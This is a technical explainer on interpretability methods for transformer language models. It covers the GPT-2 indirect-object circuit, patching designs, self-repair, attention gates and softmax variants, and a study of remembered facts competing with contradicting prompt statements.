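Wang and colleagues used these methods to study how GPT-2 Small handles the two-name task, also called indirect object identification. In their example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and was higher in 99.3% of them.

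These figures compare only the two names, and the correct name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. That result may differ because other words count as errors there.

The donor sentences had the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first patched each head's path to the logits and found that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 did the most to favour the correct name. These heads, called name movers, gave that name 0.59 of their attention on average and copied it to the output.

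To check that the three heads copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's OV circuit. For all three, the name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Path patching also identified two negative heads, L11H10 and the copy-suppressing L10H7.

Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries to find out why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". The results pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mainly to the second "John" and write a signal that steers the name movers away from the first one, which is largely why the name movers attend to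 "Mary".

The signal could identify "John" by name or by position. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

| Name in the signal | Position of "John" | Position of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
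| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t .$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the signal gives the position of "John" and −1 if it gives the position of "Mary", and $t$ is 1 for the name "John", 0 for a random name and −1 for "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as the name. When both signals point to "Mary", the name movers copy "John", and the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

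The position signal comes from heads that act at the second "John" and attend to the first "John" or to the token after it. Changing the position information in these heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads had caused, while changing only the name caused less than 8%.

This account suggests that repeating both names would make the model more likely to choose the wrong one. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that mentioned "John" again gave a difference of 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

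The full circuit has 26 heads. With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, it kept 87% of the logit difference. But removing certain sets of heads had very different effects on the circuit and the whole model, with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, so the circuit misses something important. The researchers did not study what the feedforward blocks contribute. In GPT-2 Medium, some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name, so the details may not hold even in a slightly larger model.

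### One patch that separates three explanations

Larger models also use several kinds of information to find an answer in the prompt. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed a patch that measures how much each kind matters. Their prompts list items that belong together, as in this example:

| Place in the list | Target prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
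| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the donor run into the target run, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. Each explanation predicts a different result:

- **Positional retrieval:** The stream contains the place of the group to look up. Ann's group is second in the donor prompt, so the answer should be "jam".
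- **Lexical retrieval:** The stream contains the name in the question. The model should look for Ann in the target prompt and answer "ale".
- **Reflexive retrieval:** The stream contains a pointer to the answer word itself. The donor's answer is "pie", which also appears in the target prompt, so the model should answer "pie".

If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

A pointer to the answer is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" The word "Tim" comes before "tea", and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the position of "Tim" contains no information about tea. The model can't search for a name marked as loving tea, so it has to find the group in an earlier step and create a pointer to "Tim".

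Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on every model and ten tasks on two of the models. With 20 groups in the prompt, positional retrieval determined nearly all answers when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive prediction, and most of the rest came from groups near the one that positional retrieval pointed to. Lexical retrieval mattered most when the answer was the last word of its group, and reflexive retrieval when it was the first.

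To test whether the patch had copied the answer "pie" or a pointer to it, the researchers changed the donor's answer to "cod", which did not appear in the target prompt. The patch then no longer produced the donor's answer. One layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the same kind of patch made the model output "cod". The earlier layer therefore seems to contain a pointer, which fails when the word is missing from the target prompt.

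The researchers then fitted a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\} .$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval predict. The positional term is a bell curve that also supports neighbouring groups and is wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each support a single group. To fit the weights, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three groups.

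The table shows how closely versions of the formula matched the answer probabilities of Gemma-2 2B, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | Answer comes first in its group | Answer comes last in its group |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Only the exact positional group | 0.42 | 0.45 |
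| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Using only the exact position does worse than assuming all groups are equally likely. The full formula fits very well, but the comparison uses probabilities averaged over many patches and covers only the 20 candidate answers. The comparison doesn't show that the formula can predict the answer to a single prompt.

Prompt length also changed the balance. When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler in total, lexical retrieval lost influence, and positional retrieval became very imprecise in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

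The same design could test why a model prefers a label to a note, but it would need four colours instead of two, so that each of three explanations, and a patch with no effect, would predict a different answer. The patch also replaces the whole residual stream, so it shows what kind of information decides the answer but not which heads carry it.

### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, had taken over. The negative heads also changed, and one of them, L10H7, began to favour the correct name. This is self-repair, in which later components compensate for a change to an earlier one.

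Copy suppression explains part of this, because the negative heads have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. These heads can also compensate for each other, because removing L10H7 leaves more for L11H10 to suppress. The backup heads instead attend to "Mary" more, and copy it more, when the name movers are no longer copying it.

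McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, which could teach a network to cope with missing parts, caused the effect. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feedforward blocks, which normally lowered the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

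Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in the logit} - \text{change in the head's direct effect}.$$

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so ablation results can't be corrected by multiplying them by a constant.

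Some self-repair happens without any other component changing what it does. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If the correct token's logit is 15, amplifying it by 2% adds 0.3, which offsets more than half of a 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

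This problem affects the logit difference less, because amplifying a difference of 1 by 2% adds only 0.02. Amplification also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always amplified the remaining logits, while resample ablation did so 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

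Self-repair usually makes a head look less important than it was in the original run. This may explain why the Pythia-1B head with the strongest direct effect on the repeated name caused the smallest loss when researchers replaced it. Redundancy can also hide a head's importance. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, even though removing both has a large one.

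Self-repair can distort a comparison between inputs. Suppose the heads that carry "red" have backups and the heads that carry "blue" do not. Removing each group in turn would make the path from "blue" look more important, even if both paths contributed equally before the removal. The problem is smaller when the goal is only to find the most important heads. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they usually stand out even after partial repair.

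Edits to attention scores can trigger compensation too. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of selected heads, the model gave generic aunt names instead. They had to steer roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate by starting to attend to "Sally", but they have not yet studied this in detail.

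### Checking an intervention

A large enough edit may change the answer no matter which heads receive it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* therefore repeats every patch on the same number of randomly chosen heads. It also ranks the heads on one group of prompts, chooses how many to patch on a second group, and tests the chosen heads once on a third. Without this separation, some of the effect could come from picking heads that happened to work best on the test prompts.

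The donor prompt also needs a control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses donors that follow the same rule but contain different tokens. For the key example, one could patch from a prompt where the label reads green and the note reads yellow. If this patch changes the logit difference as much as patching from the donor with red and blue swapped, the head probably carries the format of the statements rather than their colours.

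Running each test with and without frozen attention patterns helps to show how an edit works. If the effect disappears when later heads can't change their attention, the edit works by redirecting that attention, and if it remains, the edit works mostly through the information those heads carry. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching the whole state kept 90% of its effect with attention weights frozen. Both results are needed because freezing prevents compensation but also blocks the model's normal response to an edit.

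If an edit pushes the difference between two scores beyond its normal range, a change in the answer shows that the head can decide between the colours, but not that it normally does. For example, an input with a weight of 0.001 needs a score increase of about 6.9 to reach a weight of one half, but the scores of "red" and "blue" may normally differ by at most 2 across the conflict prompts. It is better to try several smaller edits in both directions, such as halving and doubling the ratio between the two weights, and check whether the logit difference changes steadily.

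## What gates do to competing inputs and how to measure it

A head can attend strongly to "red" and still pass on little of what it reads, because some models multiply the head's values or its output by a gate. The gate is usually the output of a sigmoid function, a number between 0 and 1. Attention weights don't include this number, so a researcher who records only the weights will miss its effect. A gate's effect on two competing inputs depends on where the model applies it and which position the model computes it from.

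### What a gate can do from each position

The simplest output gate multiplies everything a head writes at the answer position by one number $g$:

$$\text{output} = g \sum_j a_j v_j W_O .$$

This gate scales "red" and "blue" by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio. It can still change the model's answer, because the head's contribution is added to those from the rest of the model. If the head puts "red" ahead by 0.4 and the rest of the model puts "blue" ahead by 0.3, "red" leads by 0.1. A gate of 0.5 cuts the head's contribution to 0.2, and "blue" then leads by 0.1.

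An elementwise output gate has a separate number for each dimension of the head's output, before the matrix $W_O$:

$$\text{output} = \Big(g \odot \sum_j a_j v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_j a_j\,(g \odot v_j)\, W_O .$$

It can favour one word if the values of the two words use different dimensions. A value gate goes further, because the model computes a separate gate $g_j$ at each source position:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j\, g_j\, v_j W_O .$$

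In this invented example, the head gives "red" a weight of 0.6 and "blue" a weight of 0.4. The value of "red" is (2, 0) and the value of "blue" is (0, 2). The first dimension raises the logit of "red" and the second raises the logit of "blue" at the same rate.

| Gate | Contribution of "red" | Contribution of "blue" | Lead of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.2, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| One output gate of 0.5 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.2 |
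| Elementwise output gate (0.2, 0.9) | (0.24, 0) | (0, 0.72) | −0.48 |
| Value gates of 0.1 for "red" and 1 for "blue" | (0.12, 0) | (0, 0.8) | −0.68 |

The elementwise gate works here only because the two values lie in different dimensions. If the head wrote "red" as (2, 0) and "blue" as (−2, 0), every elementwise gate would scale both by the same factor, but a value gate could still suppress either one on its own.

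Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, proves that a value gate does two things at once:

$$\sum_j a_j g_j v_j = Z \sum_j \tilde a_j v_j , \qquad Z = \sum_j a_j g_j , \qquad \tilde a_j = \frac{a_j g_j}{Z} .$$

The gate redistributes the weights and then scales the whole output by $Z$. In the example, the shares of "red" and "blue" become 0.13 and 0.87, and $Z$ is 0.46. Lowering the score of "red" by 2.3 would give the same shares, but the softmax would raise the weight of "blue" by the amount "red" lost. The gate leaves the contribution of "blue" at 0.8, so it suppresses "red" without selecting "blue".

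A value gate can depend only on the text up to and including its own token, while an output gate at the answer position can depend on the whole prompt. The value gate on "red" therefore cannot depend on a later contradiction or on a question at the end. The value gate on a later "blue" can depend on the contradiction, since earlier layers may already have brought information about "red" to that position. Reversing the two statements therefore also changes which word's value gate could depend on the contradiction.

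### The Qwen team's experiments

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team and university researchers, is the largest comparison of attention gates. It compares over 30 variants of two kinds of model: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.54 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters.

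They placed gates at five points: on the queries, the keys, the values, the output of each head, and the final output of the attention block. The table shows results for the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Variant | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| No gate, 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
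| Head output, elementwise | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Head output, one number per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Values, elementwise | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Queries, elementwise | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| Keys, elementwise | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Final output of the block | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |

The elementwise output gate did best, and extra heads with the same number of parameters did not match it. But a gate with one number per head gave 88% of the improvement in perplexity while adding less than 1% as many parameters. Such a gate cannot change the relative contributions of inputs within a head, so most of the gain doesn't depend on changing them.

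In a dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the output gate lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130. It also made training more stable. With 48 layers and a high learning rate, the model without a gate failed to train, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.078.

Qiu and colleagues then recorded the gate values on test text, along with the average share of attention on the first token.

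| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Output, elementwise | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Output, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Output, elementwise, same for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Values, elementwise | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Output, elementwise, same for every prompt | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
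| Output, elementwise, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The attention sink almost disappears when each head has its own output gate that depends on the current token. According to the paper's text, shared gates and value gates do not reduce attention to the first token, but the figures show a drop of more than a third.

### Two explanations for the gain

Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to non-linearity and sparsity. On non-linearity, they note that each value passes through two matrices, the one that creates it and then $W_O$, with only a weighted average in between. Two matrices in a row are equivalent to one, which limits what the head can compute. A gate between them adds a non-linear step. This fits the finding that a gate after $W_O$ hardly helped.

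A gate that was the same for every prompt still lowered perplexity to 5.917. The researchers attribute this to non-linearity too, but such a gate only multiplies each dimension by a fixed number, which is a linear operation that $W_O$ could absorb. The gain must have another cause, such as easier training or chance. The paper gives only one result for each variant, so small differences between variants may be noise.

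The researchers use "sparsity" to mean that most gate values are close to zero, and that the input determines which ones. The evidence that sparsity helps is better. A gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 is still non-linear but cannot be sparse, and it improved performance less than half as much as the ordinary gate.

They further suggest that the gate filters out context that is irrelevant to the current token. They infer this from the low gate values and the weaker sink, and did not measure which inputs lost influence. The gate may have a simpler role, largely replacing the sink as the way to keep the outputs of idle heads small. They found that the average size of the heads' outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the size in the model without a gate.

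Later work supports this simpler role. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with different gates. Their measure of how common sinks are fell from 46.0% to 6.4% with one gate per head and to 4.5% with an elementwise gate. A single gate for all heads left it at 31.2%, and gates that did not depend on the input left it above 41%. They conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate, and that a model stops using sinks once it has a real gate. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all versions, so removing sinks did not in itself improve predictions much.

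*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) attributes part of the decline in sinks to training, where the gate weakens the gradient through the values of sink positions. Gated and ungated models therefore learn different keys and values, so comparing them doesn't show what switching off the gate in a trained model would do.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the Qwen evidence only covers models of up to 15 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. At that context length, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context test and the ungated one scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues released their gated models, and according to Wang, production models have since adopted the design. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead use a learned sink term in each head.

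### Can a gate filter individual inputs?

Wang tried to separate the benefit of turning down a whole head from the benefit of filtering single inputs, using models with 10 to 350 million parameters. A learned sink term can only turn down a whole head, so any further benefit from adding a value gate should come from filtering. By this calculation, filtering accounted for 16% of the combined benefit in the smallest models and 46% in the largest.

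These shares come from very small improvements. In the largest models, the sink term and value gate together reduced perplexity by about 2%. The benefit of the sink term alone varied about twentyfold across three training runs, so the 46% is uncertain. Wang also counts the scaling by $Z$ as filtering, although it reduces the whole head's output.

A second experiment tests filtering more directly. Wang added unrelated value vectors, as noise, to the shortest quarter of the values in each head. The table shows the results for models with 124 million parameters at a moderate noise level and at twice that level. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

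| Model | Attention on affected positions | Rise in loss, moderate noise | Rise in loss, double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 |
| Learned sink term | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| Value gate based on length | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 |
| Value gate based on content | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 |

The model with the sink term was more robust because it attended less to the noisy positions. The model with the length-based gate attended to them more than the ungated model did. Moderate noise still harmed it less, so the gate must have removed much of the noise. With double the noise, the vectors became long enough to pass through the gate.

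None of these studies measured gates under a controlled conflict between inputs. Qiu and colleagues recorded gate values on ordinary test text, Sun and colleagues used sentences from the web, and Wang added noise that did not favour any particular answer. Their results show what gates can do, but not whether a gate reduces the losing colour's contribution when a prompt gives conflicting colours for Anna's key.

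### Forget gates

Recurrent and linear-attention layers store the past differently. They don't keep a separate key and value for each position, but add every input to a running state of fixed size. A forget gate $f_t$ shrinks the old state at each step:

$$S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t , \qquad \text{output}_t = q_t S_t = \sum_{j \le t} \Big( \prod_{m=j+1}^{t} f_m \Big) (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j .$$

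An input's influence is therefore multiplied by every later gate. If each gate is 0.9, 0.12 of the original influence remains after 20 steps. In basic linear attention, every gate equals 1, so the influence doesn't fade. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of product for Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose gates have many entries instead of a single number.

Suppose "red" came 20 steps ago and "blue" 8 steps ago. If every gate is 0.9, 0.12 of "red" remains and 0.43 of "blue", an advantage of 3.5 to 1 for "blue". The 12 gates after "red", up to and including the one at "blue", create this entire advantage. The 8 gates after "blue" shrink both words equally, so with one gate per step, filler after both words doesn't change the ratio. A gate of 0.1 at "blue" would reduce "red" tenfold, which is how a layer could overwrite an old value while reading a new one.

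The state in the formula has no denominator, so adding "blue" reduces "red" only through the gates. Wang describes the forgetting transformer, which combines forget gates with the softmax. Its learned decay changes the attention weights, but they still sum to 1, so any weight "red" loses goes to the other inputs.

### Gates in feedforward blocks

Most current language models also have gates in their feedforward blocks, which are often called MLPs. Sun and colleagues give the usual form:

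$$\text{output} = W_{\text{down}} \big( \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x \big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the same residual stream. The multiplier isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1. It is 2.86 for $z = 3$ and −0.14 for $z = -3$, so it can amplify a signal or slightly reverse it.

When a feedforward block processes the answer position, attention has already mixed information from "red" and "blue" there. The block can scale the directions that represent the colours, but it cannot reduce the weight on a source position.

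This kind of gate could also widen the gap between competing signals. If a neuron's two readings respond to the same direction and the signal is strong, the output grows roughly with the square of the signal. In two such neurons, signals of 3 for "red" and 2 for "blue" would become about 9 and 4. Sun and colleagues found this squaring in a few blocks of Llama 2 7B, where it creates extremely large activations, but they did not test whether it also happens between competing answers.

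Researchers also call the router in mixture-of-experts models a gate. In the Qwen team's model, the router scores 128 experts, which are alternative feedforward blocks, and sends each token to the 8 with the highest scores. This is a competition between experts rather than inputs, so a high routing weight at "red" doesn't mean that "red" is winning against other inputs.

### Changing the softmax

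Some models change the competition by replacing or adjusting the softmax. One method adds a learned constant to the denominator, which works like a sink with no value vector. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, prove that this equals an ordinary softmax followed by a gate:

$$\frac{\exp(s_j)}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_m)} = a_j \,\sigma\Big( \log \sum_m \exp(s_m) - b \Big) .$$

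The gate is the same for every input, so it doesn't change the ratio between the weights of "red" and "blue". But it does reduce how much a new input lowers the existing weights. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2 and 0, adding a fourth input cut the first input's weight by 41%. With a sink term of $b = 5$, the cut would be only 10%, because most of the new input's weight would come from the sink.

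A length-scaled softmax multiplies every score by $c \log n$ for $n$ inputs. The ratio between two weights then depends on length:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = n^{\,c\,(s_i - s_j)} .$$

With $c = 0.43$, a score difference of 1 between two inputs gives a weight ratio of 7.2 among 100 inputs and 52 among 10,000. In an ordinary softmax, the ratio is 2.7 in both cases. Adding filler text alone can therefore increase the leading input's weight relative to the others in such a model.

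A sparse softmax can give weak inputs a weight of exactly zero. The simplest version subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from each score and sets negative results to zero:

$$a_j = \max(0,\, s_j - \tau) , \quad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that the weights sum to 1.}$$

Sparsemax turns scores of 1, 0.6 and −1 into weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Adding an input with a score of 0 changes none of these weights, whereas softmax would give it some weight and reduce the others. Sparsemax also needs different measurements. The difference between two nonzero weights equals the difference between their scores, and the log-ratio is undefined if one weight is zero. Attribution patching would miss an input whose score is below the threshold for nonzero weight, because a small change to that score has no effect.

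*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* combines a sparse softmax with a learned length factor for each head. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, its model reached 95.3% accuracy on an artificial recall task with 65,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues instead replace the exponential with a smoother function, set all below-average weights to zero and raise the remaining weights to a power, which widens the gaps between inputs. They report almost constant prediction loss at up to 16 times the training length in a 124-million-parameter model, though both this result and the recall result are small-scale.

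Gollapudi and colleagues compared a sink term and a length-scaled softmax on a harder task. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the one document that answers a query. The training prompts contained 256 documents, and the test prompts contained up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. They also tried a shortlist, which keeps only the 256 documents with the highest attention scores in a middle layer. The table shows how often the model's first choice was right on two sets of questions.

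| Method | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 95.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| Learned sink term | 96.5% | 2.5% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| Length-scaled softmax | 95.5% | 16.5% | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| Shortlist | 96.0% | 18.8% | 98.2% | 78.5% |

The sink term helped little, as one would expect from a gate that doesn't change the ratio between documents. The researchers used it only in training, but leaving it on for the tests gave almost the same result on MS MARCO (2.8%). The paper reports the MS MARCO result for the length-scaled softmax as 17.8% in its text and 16.5% in its table.

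Their measurements also show why length scaling helped only partly. In the heads that found documents, the right document's share of attention fell from 0.82 to 0.002 as the number of documents grew. Its log-odds against all other documents fell by 7.94. Dilution from having 20 times as many documents accounts for only 3.00 of that drop. The other 4.94 came from the right document's score falling relative to the rest.

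### Measuring gates in a conflict prompt

A researcher measures gates by recording the output gates at the answer position and the value gates at both colour words. For elementwise gates, the researcher records the full vectors, because a mean can hide opposite changes in different dimensions. In a recurrent layer with one forget gate per step, the useful number is the sum of the logarithms of the gates from the step after the first colour word through the second colour word.

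A head's gate value is most naturally compared with the same head's value on the control prompts, rather than with a fully open gate. The average gate value in the Qwen team's best model is 0.12, so a value that low does not by itself indicate unusually strong suppression.

The next step is to calculate what each word contributes after the gates. For source position $j$, an output gate $g^{\text{out}}$ and a value gate $g_j$, the contribution to the logit difference is

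$$c_j = a_j \left( \frac{\gamma \odot \big( (g^{\text{out}} \odot g_j v_j)\, W_O \big)}{\text{rms}(x)} \cdot \big( W_U[\text{red}] - W_U[\text{blue}] \big) \right) .$$

In a model with only one kind of gate, the other gate's value is 1. Recalculating $c_j$ with the average gate from the control prompts shows how much the gate changed word $j$'s contribution. If the gate shrank both words' contributions by the same factor, it reduced the whole head's output, whereas if it shrank only the contribution of "red", it suppressed that word specifically.

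Wang summarises this for value gates with selectivity, the attention-weighted standard deviation of the gate values. For attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and gates of 0.1 and 1, selectivity is 0.44. It would be 0 if both gates were equal. Selectivity doesn't show which word the gate favours, so the ratio of the two gates should be reported with it.

Gollapudi and colleagues used a similar split by source to compare how much the right document and the others contributed to a layer's output. As the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, the right document's contribution fell from 0.91 to 0.01 of the output's length, while the total length shrank by only 36%. The layer was by then mostly writing content from the wrong documents. Neither the total output nor a single gate value would have shown this.

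To test whether the gate affects the answer, one can fix it at its control average and run the rest of the model as usual. Fixing it at 1 is a poor test, because a head with an average gate of 0.12 would write about eight times as much as usual.

Patching can separate the effect of the gates from that of the attention weights. If the label gives red and the note gives blue, a suitable donor is the same prompt with "label" and "note" swapped and the colours left in place. In the earlier example, the logit differences for these prompts were 0.9 and −1.3, a gap of 2.2. Suppose that patching only the gates lowers the original prompt's logit difference from 0.9 to 0.5, patching only the attention weights lowers it to −0.6, and patching both lowers it to −1.0. The gates then account for 18% of the gap, the weights for 68% and the two together for 86%. The separate effects won't always add up to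 the combined effect, because a nearly closed gate also hides most of the effect of a change in attention.

Patching one layer also changes the gates in later layers, since the model computes them from the altered residual stream. Comparing the patch's effect when those later gates are free to change with its effect when they are frozen shows how much of the effect passes through them. In a model without attention gates, the share of attention that doesn't go to the sink can replace an output gate in these measurements if the sink's value vector is close to zero.

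## A full example: a remembered fact against a contradicting statement in the prompt

Several groups have used the methods described so far to study the same conflict, and they disagree about what it shows. The prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Google", the answer stated in the prompt, or with "Apple", the answer remembered from training.

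### The original study

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built 10,000 prompts of this form for GPT-2 Small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, which has about 60 times as many parameters. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a plausible false answer. According to the paper, they kept only facts where both answers are single tokens and the model gives the true answer when the prompt omits the false statement.

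GPT-2 Small preferred the stated answer in 96% of the prompts and Pythia-6.9B in 70%. (One sentence in the paper credits the 96% to the remembered answer, but this is a slip.)

To find where "Google" gains its lead, the researchers calculated how much each attention block and each feedforward block adds to the logits at the last position. The attention blocks contributed more in almost every layer. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a 2025 reproduction by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, reports the sizes of these contributions for GPT-2 Small. The largest attention contributions to the stated answer's lead were about 1.3, in layers 7 and 9, and the largest feedforward contributions were about 0.7. The first five layers added almost nothing.

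A few heads accounted for most of the attention effect. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favoured the stated answer. The first three are the name movers from the two-name task, so they apparently copy other kinds of words too. L10H7 and L11H10, the two negative heads from that task, together made up 70% of all the contributions against the stated answer.

All of these heads attend mainly to "Google", whichever answer they help. L10H7 and L11H10 help "Apple" only by lowering the logit of "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, more than any other head in the network. They add less to the "Apple" logit than the average head in their layers.

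Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight that these two heads give to the stated answer, after the softmax. They tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 made the model give the remembered answer most often. The share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 Small. The same edit to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

This edit is so strong that any attention weight above 0.2 becomes larger than 1, which a softmax can never produce. If the heads affect the "Google" logit only by reading that word, the edit lowers the logit by roughly another 8.7 (4 × (1.13 + 1.05)), compared with final logits of around 15 for the two answers. Results from an edit this far outside the normal range don't show that the two heads usually decide the answer.

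Removing the heads is a better test of their normal role. It lowered the share of remembered answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so the heads change the answer in only about 3.5% of the prompts in the unedited model. The logit difference would be a better measure here, because a share that starts at 4% can't fall by much.

### A similar study with capital cities

A year earlier, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied how a false capital in the prompt, such as "London" for Poland, competes with the remembered one, "Warsaw". They paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B gave the stated city in 26% of them, the remembered one in 43%, and another answer in almost a third.

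The model relied on memory more often for countries that appear frequently in its training text. It was also less likely to use the stated city if that city was common in the training text. Larger models gave more remembered answers, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution on 200 prompts to find a memory head, L15H7, which pushes the model towards the remembered capital. They then multiplied everything the head writes by −0.7. The share of stated cities rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of remembered ones fell from 43% to 4%. (The abstract gives 88% for the stated cities.)

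A negative multiplier makes L15H7 write against "Warsaw" instead of in favour of it, so the 86.2% doesn't show what the model would do without the head. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising remembered answers from 43% to 50%.

The most effective edit in each study suppressed one answer. Ortu and colleagues strengthened two heads that suppress "Google", and Yu and colleagues made a head that normally supports "Warsaw" suppress it. The effect sizes aren't comparable, though, because the first edit changed a single attention weight per head and the second changed a head's entire output.

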